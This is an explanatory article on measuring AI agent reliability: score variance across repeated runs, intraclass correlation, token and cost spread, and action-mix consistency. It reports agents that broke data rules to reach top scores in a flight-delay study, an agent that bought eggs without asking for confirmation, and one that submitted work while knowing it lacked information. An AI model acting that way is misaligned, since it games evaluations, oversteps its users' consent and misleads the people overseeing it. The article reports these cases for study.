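| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

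The gap between the best and worst of the ten totals ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. These gaps are about what the standard deviations imply. For ten draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.2 points at the smallest standard deviation in the table and 5.5 at the largest.

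The independence formula also fits these results. If $v=p(1-p)$ for a task, the chance that five runs include both a pass and a failure is $5v(1-v)$. Since *v* is at most 1/4, the average of *v* lies between *m*/5 and *m*/3.75, where *m* is the share of tasks with both outcomes, or pass@5 minus pass^5. At the recommended temperature, *m* was 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym and 27.1% for Devstral-2 with nano-agent. The formula predicts standard deviations of 1.2–1.4 points for the first and 1.0–1.2 for the second. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 and 1.1, so there is little sign that anything raised or lowered the scores of whole runs.

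Setting the temperature to zero did not make the totals steadier. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and the same in the other two. A standard deviation based on ten totals is uncertain by about a quarter, so these figures do not prove temperature zero increases the spread. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's accuracy by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Lower temperatures seem to help more when a model answers a question in a single response, perhaps because one early difference in an agent's run can change every later step. On CRUXEval, a set of short questions about code, Wang found that chance differences between answers were the main source of noise at temperature 0.8 but not at 0.2.

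These spreads are large compared with the improvements that papers often report. If a total has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Single runs of two identical agents would then differ by more than two points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be noise, and they recommend running each agent several times.

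### One task repeated 52 times

A company that uses an agent for one particular job can't rely on luck averaging out over 500 tasks. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They asked agents to improve working code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They then tested the result on a million flights the agents never saw and measured its AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the original code scored 0.7148.

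Six agents each did the same job 52 times with the same instructions, data and computing budget. The agents combined each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a gap of 0.0095. The standard deviation of the median agent's scores across its own runs was larger, at 0.0107.

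Every run that followed the rules beat the original code, so all the agents were useful. But a few runs per agent were not enough to show reliably which was best. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents that used the same model by averaging three runs of each, and the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs. Distinguishing agents this close in performance would take tens of runs of each, or more.

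Some of the variation reflects how much computing the agent chose to do. Among runs of the same agent, the rank correlation between computing time and score was 0.55. This doesn't show that forcing an agent to compute more would raise its score, because an agent whose search is going well may choose to run longer.

#### The highest scores came from runs that broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules. Five trained on a labeled file meant only for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights the model had to predict. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695 and the median standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107, while the gap between the agents' averages hardly changes.

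A few unusual runs can therefore inflate a standard deviation, and the top-scoring runs should be checked closely. Nobody had leaked the hidden flights, and the runs that trained on the extra file may have produced better models because they used more data from the same year. Those runs were still unacceptable under the rules, and anyone choosing by score alone would have picked one of them.

#### Keeping the best of several runs

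Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a team made three attempts, rejected any that broke the rules, and kept the one with the best score on the evaluation file. The median AUC on the hidden flights rose by 0.0081, from 0.7412 to 0.7493. With ten attempts it rose by 0.0136. The main benefit was protection against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

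Keeping the best of three runs worked because the evaluation file and the hidden flights, both from 2006, ranked an agent's runs almost identically. On flights from 2007, the gain from doing so shrank to 0.0022. The median standard deviation fell to 0.0060 and the gap between the agents' averages to 0.0021, so scores still varied more between runs of one agent than between agents. How much scores vary depends on the test data as well as the agent.

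### Intraclass correlation

Whether a standard deviation of 0.1 is large depends on how much the scores differ for other reasons. The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between runs with the variation between tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a standard measure for agents. They borrowed it from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree.

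Suppose someone picks a task at random and then one run of it. The variance of the score has two parts, the variance between the tasks' average scores, $\sigma_b^2$, and the average variance within a task, $\sigma_w^2$. The intraclass correlation is the share that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

For pass/fail outcomes, the total variance depends only on the overall accuracy *a* and equals $a(1-a)$. The part within tasks is the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$. Therefore

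$$\text{ICC}=1-\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}{a(1-a)}.$$

The ICC is 0 if the agent has the same chance of passing every task, and 1 if it always passes some tasks and always fails the others. Both values are possible at any accuracy between 0 and 100%, so accuracy does not set a lower limit on the ICC, whereas it does for outcome consistency. At 50% accuracy the two measures are equal. If an agent passes everything or nothing, there is no variance and the ICC is undefined.

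For the *AgentLens* runs, the average variance within tasks was 0.128. The accuracy was 72.5%, which implies a total variance of 0.725 × 0.275, or 0.199, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 − 0.128/0.199, or about 0.36. The ICC for GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun*, where only two tasks had both passes and failures, is 0.93.

#### What the measure shows on GAIA

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions, which are sorted into three levels of difficulty. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and variance figures.

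| Level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Average variance within tasks | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.078 | 0.69 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.054 | 0.78 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.74 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.83 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 | 0.62 |

On the hardest questions, GPT-5 had twice the ICC of GPT-4o but also twice the variance within tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the ICC that GPT-5 was much more consistent, but GPT-4o ranks higher on outcome consistency, which reflects how often two runs agree. GPT-4o failed almost every time, so its runs rarely disagreed. The ICC reflects how well a single run separates the tasks an agent can do from those it can't, and GPT-4o's few successes were too scattered to show which questions it could solve.

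On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77% against 64%) but less consistent by both measures. Its ICC was lower (0.50 against 0.74) and its variance within tasks was higher (0.089 against 0.063).

#### The task set affects the result

If an agent passes every task in a benchmark 90% of the time, the variance within each task is 0.09 and the variance between tasks is 0, so the ICC is 0. Adding an equal number of harder tasks that the agent passes 10% of the time leaves the variance within each task at 0.09, but accuracy falls to 50%, which raises the total variance to 0.25. The ICC rises to 0.64, although the agent has not changed. Its outcome consistency is 0.64 on both the original and the expanded benchmark.

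This makes fixed thresholds hard to justify. Mustahsan and colleagues adopt a convention from clinical research that treats values of 0.75 and above as good and those below 0.5 as poor. They acknowledge that a low value may simply mean the tasks are similar in difficulty. Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes the effect of task selection, but accuracy still affects the total variance.

They also argue that when a developer replaces an agent inside a larger system, a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. Under that rule, a developer could reject an update that almost any user would prefer. Suppose an agent always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its ICC is 1. An update gives it a 95% chance of passing each task it used to fail and leaves the others unchanged. Accuracy rises to 98%, but the ICC drops to 0.03 because the agent's pass rates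 now hardly differ between tasks.

Like the estimate of outcome consistency, the ICC estimate tends to be too high when there are few runs. With $K$ runs per task, chance variation in the observed success rates adds $\sigma_w^2/K$ to Mustahsan and colleagues' figure for the variance between tasks. For GPT-4o on Level 1, they reported an ICC of 0.56 with 64 runs and 0.65 with two. The extra term alone would raise the ICC from 0.56 to about 0.64. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/K$ from the variance of the observed rates removes most of this bias.

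#### Variation from the choice of tasks

Repeating a benchmark shows how much its total varies on a fixed set of tasks, but not how much it would change with different tasks of the same kind. Wang therefore warns against using the standard deviation of repeated totals as the margin of error for an agent's general ability. More runs reduce only the uncertainty caused by variation between runs of the same task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that example, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimated ability by a third, and even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

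### Separating the grader from the agent

Regrading stored runs also shows how much of the spread in scores comes from the grader. If each run gets *G* independent gradings, the variance of the runs' average scores is

$$\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{grader}}^2}{G}.$$

Subtracting the grader's variance from the total variance of the scores leaves the agent's own variance. In the five-run example, the total variance is 0.072. If regrading the same runs gave a standard deviation of 0.1, the grader would account for 0.01 of that variance, and the agent's standard deviation would be 0.25 instead of 0.27. The two sources of variance can't be separated with only one grading per run, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks with language-model judges, uses three repetitions.

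The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) applied this design to chatbots that answer questions about office documents. It collected three sets of answers from each of three models, and a panel of three judge models graded each set three times. The standard deviation of the total was 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points between sets of answers and 0.15 to 0.18 between gradings of the same set. Collecting more sets of answers was therefore a better use of the budget than grading each set more times.

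Individual grades can be much noisier than totals. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, graded the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. Random variation in their grades made up 44.7% of the variance in scores. The office benchmark's totals were steadier, partly because they average many judgments from three judges.

Mustahsan and colleagues used o4-mini to judge whether answers were correct. They did not measure how consistently it graded, but they expected any inconsistency to have little effect. Random grading errors would have lowered the intraclass correlation (ICC) and made the agents look less consistent than they were. Grading the same answers again would reveal such errors, but not a mistake that o4-mini makes every time.

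In the flight-delay study, a program graded the agents' work. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the flight-delay models from a sample of the agents' finished code, the scores changed by no more than about 0.0002, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs. Almost all the variation therefore arose while the agents were working, and some of it may have come from changes in the hosted services that ran the LLMs.

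## How much tokens, cost, time and steps vary

Resource consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of a task use similar amounts of tokens, money and time and take a similar number of steps. Two runs can pass the same test and still differ greatly in resource use. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. A company could hardly budget for such an agent, and the larger runs might exceed its provider's rate limits.

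### From the coefficient of variation to a score

A standard deviation of 10,000 tokens is large for a task that usually takes 20,000 tokens but negligible for one that takes 5 million. The coefficient of variation (CV) accounts for this by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. It has no units, so you can use it to compare variation in tokens, dollars and seconds.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the coefficient $\text{CV}_r=s_r/\bar x_r$ for each recorded resource *r*, average the results over all *m* resources, and convert the average into a score:

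$$C_{\text{res}}=e^{-(\text{CV}_1+\text{CV}_2+\cdots+\text{CV}_m)/m}.$$

If resource use never varies, the score is 1. An average coefficient of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61, and an average of 1 gives 0.37.

In the five-run example, the agent used 20,000, 24,000, 22,000, 50,000 and 14,000 tokens. The mean is 26,000 and the standard deviation is 13,900, so the coefficient of variation is 0.536 and the score is exp(−0.536), or 0.59. The three successful runs alone have a mean of 22,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000, which gives a coefficient of 0.09 and a score of 0.91.

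### Whether failed runs count

Princeton's documents are inconsistent about which of these two scores to use. The appendix to Rabanser and colleagues' paper includes only successful runs, to keep variation in cost separate from the ways an agent fails. The paper's table of definitions doesn't mention this restriction, and Princeton's methodology page explicitly includes all runs regardless of outcome. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which runs they include.

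Counting only successful runs leaves out the cost of failures, which the user usually pays for too. In the example, it removes the most expensive of the five runs. An agent that either succeeds cheaply or fails at great expense would get a nearly perfect score. Counting only successes also excludes every task with fewer than two of them, because measuring spread takes at least two runs.

Counting all runs lets the success rate affect the score. Suppose an agent always uses 20,000 tokens when it succeeds and 80,000 when it fails. Over many runs it would score 1 if it always succeeded, 0.55 if it succeeded half the time, and 1 if it always failed. An agent that hits its step limit on every run can also look very consistent.

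Variation can validly be measured over successful runs alone, which shows how steady the agent is when it works, or over all runs, which shows how much the bill may vary. Reporting both, along with the average cost of a failed run, avoids ambiguity.

### Where the score misleads

Resource use is usually skewed. A run can't use fewer than zero tokens, but an agent that gets stuck can use many times the normal amount. Because the standard deviation squares each distance from the mean, one such run can largely determine it. In the example, run 4 accounts for 74% of the sum of squared distances, and removing it lowers the coefficient from 0.54 to 0.22.

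Small samples often miss these runs. If one run in 20 uses far more resources than usual, a sample of five has a 77% chance of including none, in which case the agent will look more consistent than it is.

The largest possible coefficient also depends on the number of runs. For $K$ runs it equals $\sqrt K$, which occurs when one run accounts for all the usage. The score therefore cannot fall below 0.11 with five runs or 0.04 with ten. Near this limit, even a very large increase in one run's usage has little effect on the score. If four runs use 20,000 tokens each and the fifth uses 200,000, the score is 0.24. If the fifth uses 2 million, the score is still 0.12.

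A single rare event can push a coefficient to this limit and lower the overall score. Princeton's methodology page lists six resources: cost, time, API calls, actions, errors and latency per call. If one run of five has a single error and the others have none, the coefficient for errors is at its maximum of 2.24. Even if the other five resources never varied, the overall score would be only 0.69.

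#### Resources that move together

A longer run normally needs more calls, more tokens and more money, so a score that averages actions, API calls and cost counts the length of the run several times. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a study of coding agents by Smékal (2026), the logarithms of the number of turns and the cost had a correlation of 0.95.

Adding another resource can also change the score even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed. In the five-run example, the number of steps has a coefficient of 0.26. Averaging it with the coefficient for tokens raises the score from 0.59 to 0.67.

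Tokens tend to vary more than steps because the model rereads the earlier conversation at every call. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, build a forecasting method around this effect. If the first call reads *L* tokens and each call adds *g* tokens to the conversation, the total input over *n* calls is

$$nL+g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

An agent that starts with 10,000 input tokens and adds 2,000 per call reads 580,000 tokens over 20 calls and 1.96 million over 40, so doubling the calls multiplies the tokens by 3.4. A large file costs more if the agent opens it early rather than near the end, because every later call reads it again.

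#### Prices and waiting times

The cost and duration of a run depend partly on the service that runs the model. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed and cached. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5's prices at the time of its tests as $1.25 per million input tokens and $0.125 per million cached ones. A million input tokens would cost $1.25 with no caching and about $0.24 if 90% came from the cache, a fivefold difference even if the agent did exactly the same thing.

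If the cache keeps text for five minutes, a slow test may run longer than that, making the next call cost more. For this reason, in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) count cached and uncached tokens together. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paid flat rates in their flight-delay study, so they estimated costs by applying list prices to token counts.

Waiting times have the same problem, because a busy server slows an agent down even when the agent takes the same steps. Tokens and steps are therefore better for studying the agent, though dollars and seconds better describe what its user will experience.

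### Measures for skewed costs and budgets

The geometric standard deviation suits skewed costs better. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each run's cost, find the standard deviation of the logarithms, and raise *e* to that power:

$$\text{GSD}=\exp\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\ln x_k-\overline{\ln x}\right)^2}\right).$$

The geometric standard deviation is a factor, with 1 meaning no variation. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, a value of 1.5 means that about two thirds of runs cost between the typical amount divided by 1.5 and the typical amount times 1.5. A run at half the typical cost affects the measure as much as a run at double. In the five-run example, the value is 1.59 for all runs and 1.10 for the successful ones. The measure has no upper limit that depends on *K*, but it doesn't work for quantities that can be zero, such as errors.

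A high percentile is more directly useful for setting a spending limit, but it takes many runs to estimate. Even for the 90th percentile, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance that at least one exceeds it.

Which number a budget needs depends on what it has to cover.

| Budgeting question | Suitable measure | Value in the five-run example |
|---|---|---|
| What will a large batch of runs cost? | Mean | 26,000 tokens per run |
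| What limit will nearly every run stay under? | 95th percentile | Five runs are too few |
| How far from the typical cost is an ordinary run? | Geometric standard deviation | A factor of 1.59 |
| What does each success cost, including failed attempts? | Total use divided by successes | 43,000 tokens |

For large batches, an accurate mean matters more than the spread between runs. With a coefficient of variation of 0.54, the total for 1,000 independent runs would have a standard deviation of only 1.7% of its mean. A budget based only on successful runs can be far too low. In the last row, successful runs averaged 22,000 tokens, about half the tokens used per success when failed runs are included.

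Asking the agent to estimate its usage in advance doesn't help much. In Bai and colleagues' tests, models' predictions of their own token use correlated at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. Ouyang and colleagues repeatedly ran GPT-5.4 on 48 tasks and checked forecasts made before each run. The agent's forecast ranges, which were meant to contain 90% of the totals, contained 53%, compared with 82% for ranges produced by the researchers' method.

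### How much coding agents vary

Three studies from 2026 measured how much coding agents' costs vary between runs. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands scaffold. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Tasks that used more tokens varied more between runs.

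Trivedi and Schmitt, of the software company SonarSource, tested whether cleaner code reduces an agent's work. They wrote 33 tasks, prepared a cleaner and a messier version of the code for each, and ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each version (660 runs). Within a group of ten runs, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest, and it was more than twice the lowest in 72% of groups.

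Before comparing the two versions, the clean-code study discarded the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% away from their group's median. This makes sense for estimating the effect of clean code, which reduced input tokens by 7.1% overall, but it would be a mistake when budgeting, because the discarded runs include the most expensive ones.

Smékal ran the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 12 versions of each task description and three levels of thinking effort. Each combination had 15 runs, for a total of 2,700. Excluding the description that revealed the solution, the median geometric standard deviation was 1.34. It varied little with the wording of the task, from 1.29 to 1.40, although cutting a full specification down to a short user story raised the average cost by 29.7%.

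The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. The slope on logarithmic scales was 1.08, so a setting that cost ten times as much had about 12 times the spread. Smékal concludes that spending less is the only way to make costs more predictable, which is true in dollars. As a percentage of the average cost, though, the spread was hardly smaller for cheap settings than for expensive ones.

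These results agree more closely than they appear to. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a geometric standard deviation of 1.34 implies that the most expensive run will typically cost 1.8 times as much as the cheapest in a set of four runs, and 2.5 times as much in a set of ten. Both ratios are close to those the other two studies measured with different models and scaffolds. The same spread corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 0.3 and a resource consistency of 0.74.

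Variation of this size can easily hide a real saving. With ten runs of each version of a task, the difference between the two average costs would have a standard error of about 13%, so Trivedi and Schmitt warn that a 10% difference on a single task may be noise.

Totals are steadier, as they are for scores. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) ran a proof-writing system three times on three benchmarks. The system solved the same problems each time, at an average total cost of $970 with a coefficient of variation of 9.2%. In *AlphaLab* (2026), five repetitions of a long automated research project used between 74 and 97 million input tokens each. The repetitions shared their preparatory phases, which removed one source of variation, and many small differences probably also average out over a project that long.

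### The reported thirtyfold difference

Ouyang and colleagues, Smékal, and Trivedi and Schmitt all give a much larger figure, writing that token use on the same task can differ by a factor of up to 30. All three cite Bai and colleagues for this figure, so it is a single finding.

Smékal describes the figure as a difference between two identical runs, which is more specific than the original. Bai and colleagues give the figure in their abstract and introduction without identifying the task or the runs, and their wording doesn't make clear whether both runs used the same model. The difference could therefore partly reflect the choice of model, since Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The paper's charts of repeated runs show averages and standard deviations, and the average ratio is about two.

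A maximum ratio of 30 and an average of two can both be correct, since eight models and 500 tasks give 4,000 groups of four runs, enough to include an extreme case. But ordinary variation would produce a maximum of only five to six, assuming every group had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34 and costs followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A thirtyfold gap would more likely come from a run that stopped almost immediately, one that got stuck in a loop, or a comparison between models.

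Trivedi and Schmitt document a less extreme case in more detail. On one task, ten runs with the messier code used between 1.8 and 14.3 million input tokens, an eightfold difference. Runs with the cleaner code used between 1.4 and 10.6 million. For planning, a twofold difference between a few runs is normal and an eightfold one is possible. The thirtyfold figure is too poorly documented to use.

### Whether more expensive runs succeed more often

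On coding tasks, more expensive runs are mostly no more likely to succeed than cheaper runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and compared success rates across the ranks. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. Their introduction describes a decline at the highest costs, but their more detailed results support only a plateau.

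Agents often used the extra tokens to repeat work, viewing and editing the same files again much more often in more expensive runs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes how one different tool call can change the rest of a run, and therefore its token count.

High resource use is more strongly linked to failure when different tasks are compared. According to *SWE-Effi* (2025), which Trivedi and Schmitt cite, failed attempts used about four times as many resources as successful ones. Much of this gap may come from difficulty, because agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often. In Bai and colleagues' data, all eight models used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all solved. The difference was less than 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2, which suggests that some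 models are worse at stopping early on tasks they can't solve.

Open-ended work can be different. In the flight-delay study, where agents could keep improving a model, runs that used more computing time tended to score higher. High cost is a warning sign mainly when the task has a definite end point and the agent keeps repeating the same work.

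## Comparing which actions a run contains

Tokens and costs show how much work an agent did in a run, but not what kind of work. Two runs that cost the same can differ in whether the agent ran the tests or asked a customer for confirmation. Distributional trajectory consistency measures how similar the mix of action types is between runs, regardless of the order of the actions. It is based on how often each type occurs, so researchers must first define the types.

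### Turning a log into action types

An agent's log often contains hundreds of commands and tool calls. The five-run example labels each one as a search (S), read (R), edit (E) or test (T). Suppose the agent ran all of them through a shell, the text interface to an operating system. If a researcher records only the tool's name, every action becomes "shell" and all five runs look the same. If the researcher treats each exact command as its own type, there may be no matches, because the agent words its searches and edits slightly differently each time.

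| Coding | Action types | Score over the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name only | shell | 1 |
| Broad categories | explore (S and R), edit, test | 0.99 |
| Categories in the example | search, read, edit, test | 0.94 |
| Exact commands, none of them shared between runs | one type per command | 0 |

The agent's behavior is the same in all four rows. Merging searching and reading raises the score from 0.94 to 0.99 because it hides that the agent never read a file in run 5. Runs 4 and 5 then have the same mix, with a third of the actions in each category. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) uses a similarly broad "explore" category, which covers listing, navigating and reading files.

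Comparing agents by their action mix can mislead when their logs label actions at different levels of detail. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents on data-transformation tasks from Spider2-DBT, comparing runs of the original tasks with runs of slightly altered versions. Codex with GPT-5-mini scored 0.96 to 0.98 for consistency of action mix, and OpenHands with Kimi-K2 scored 0.83 to 0.86. But the Codex logs recorded almost every action as "exec_command", while the OpenHands logs had separate actions for editing files, running commands, tracking tasks and thinking. Codex could hardly have scored low with so few labels, so these figures don't show which agent behaved more consistently.

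Studies of coding agents usually sort shell commands into categories. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) uses read, search, edit, test and other. The name of a command is often not enough to classify it. For example, `cat` normally displays a file, but it can also write one. `cat`, `python3` and `ls` made up 69.5% of the 39,136 commands in the successful runs that *FACET* (2026) analyzed. For multipurpose commands such as `cat` and `python3`, the classification also depends on the arguments, where the output goes and what any script contains.

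Some cases require a judgment call:

- **Several commands in one turn.** *HarnessBridge* (2026) gives each turn a single category and checks for tests first, so a turn in which the agent edits a file and then tests it counts only as a test.
- **Commands that fail.** *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) includes malformed and rejected calls in the total number of actions but not in the share of each type. A run full of faulty commands can therefore have the same mix as a clean one.
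- **Actions that fit nowhere.** *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* leaves out the 8.3% of actions that match none of its eight categories.

None of these choices is wrong, but scores are comparable only if they come from the same coding.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The next step is to count the actions of each type in a run and divide by the run's total.

| Run | Search | Read | Edit | Test |
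|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Rabanser and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the shares of each action type in two runs. If a coin flip chooses one of the runs and you are told only the type of an action picked at random from it, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that this gives you about which run was chosen. It is 0 if the runs have identical shares, because the type tells you nothing about the run, and 1 if they have no action types in common, because the type then identifies the run.

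Let $p_a$ and $q_a$ be the shares of action type *a* in the two runs, and let $m_a=(p_a+q_a)/2$ be their average. Then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_a p_a\log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a}+\frac12\sum_a q_a\log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a},$$

where a type with a share of zero adds nothing to that run's sum.

For runs 1 and 5, the average shares are 1/8 for reading and 7/24 for each of the other types. The first sum is 0.083 and the second is 0.193, so the divergence, which is half their total, is 0.138.

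The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs of a task, averaged over tasks:

$$C^d_{\text{traj}}=1-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}\left(P_t^{(i)},P_t^{(j)}\right).$$

The table applies this to the five-run example. The last column gives the square root of the divergence, which some researchers use instead.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Divergence | Square root |
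|---|---|---|---|
| Among runs 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 4 with run 1, 2 or 3 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.144 |
| Run 5 with run 1, 2 or 3 | 3 | 0.138 | 0.371 |
| Run 4 with run 5 | 1 | 0.104 | 0.322 |
| Average | | 0.058 | 0.187 |
| Score | | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The three successful runs have identical shares, so on their own they score 1.

Short runs tend to score lower because a few chance choices can change the share of each action type a lot. If an agent chose every action at random from four equally likely types, its runs would score about 0.87 on average with ten actions each and 0.98 with 50, even though its tendencies would be the same. Real agents don't choose actions independently, but a low score on a task that takes only a few steps may still be partly due to chance.

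### Published scores use different definitions

The table of definitions in Rabanser and colleagues' paper uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while Princeton's methodology page uses its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. The distance has the mathematical advantage that two runs can never be further apart than the sum of their distances to a third run. It also makes small differences look bigger, since a divergence of 0.01 becomes a distance of 0.1. The five-run example therefore scores 0.94 with the divergence and 0.81 with the distance.

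The score also depends on the base of the logarithm. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives the maximum divergence as log 2, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms but 0.69 with natural ones. With natural logarithms, the example would score 0.96 and no set of runs could score below 0.31.

A published score is hard to interpret without its definition. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, for instance, lists action-mix scores between 0.77 and 0.90 for 15 agents. If all pairs of runs were equally far apart, a score of 0.77 would mean a divergence of 0.23 under the paper's definition but only 0.05 under the methodology page's definition.

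Studies also differ in what they compare. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses the base-2 divergence but compares one reference run with three others instead of comparing every pair. *COGENT* (2026), which compares agents with people, computes the base-2 distance on action counts summed across many tasks. Differences between individual runs can cancel out in these totals.

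Pooled counts are better suited to describing an agent's general habits. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) built behavior profiles from 25 runs each. The median distance between two profiles of the same agent was 0.060 to 0.069, while profiles of different agents were 0.149 to 0.244 apart. The agents had recognizable habits, but any of them might still act differently when repeating a task.

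### Comparing only successful runs

The two Princeton definitions also differ in which runs they include. The paper's table uses all *K* runs of each task, but the Princeton methodology page compares only successful ones because failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons. For example, a run that crashes after three steps has an unusual mix of actions because it ended early. Excluding it shows more clearly whether the agent has a consistent way of doing the task.

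As with resource consistency, the drawback is that tasks with fewer than two successes are excluded. In the *AgentLens* tests described earlier, that would remove four of the 32 tasks. Weak agents would lose far more. On Thinkingbox, at most 129 of the 507 tasks could count toward Mistral-Large-3's score, compared with up to 360 for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores would then describe different sets of tasks, and the weaker agent's would reflect only those it found easiest. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both succeeded at least twice would be fairer but would leave even fewer tasks.

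Comparing only successful runs also hides the most troubled behavior. In the example, it removes the run in which the agent edited a file without reading one, which raises the score from 0.94 to a perfect 1. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* reports a real case from a small sample of 32 runs by a coding agent. The agent recognized that it lacked some knowledge but submitted its work anyway in four of the 16 failed runs and one of the 16 successful runs. A comparison of only the successful runs would miss four of these five cases.

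The score for successful runs helps show how an agent goes about its tasks. Anyone looking for risky behavior also needs the score for all runs, and the number of tasks used to calculate each score.

### What the score can and cannot detect

The score falls when an agent skips a kind of step in some runs or switches to a different tool. Rabanser and colleagues connect this to an incident from early 2025, when the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought some for $31.43 without asking for confirmation. They argue that comparing trajectories would flag a run in which the agent completes a purchase without asking. But this works only if the log records requests for confirmation as a separate action type and the agent asks in some of its runs, since an agent that never asks would look consistent.

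Several important differences leave the score unchanged:

- **Order.** Runs 1 and 3 differ only in order, so they count as identical. Telling them apart requires a comparison of sequences, such as edit distance.
- **Arguments.** A refund of $20 and a refund of $2,000 are the same type of action. Raj and colleagues found a milder case in their own data, where two runs called the same function but only one filled in an optional setting. Their coding treated the calls as identical.
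- **Repetition in equal proportion.** If an agent goes through the whole cycle of searching, reading, editing and testing ten times, its shares are the same as if it had done so once.

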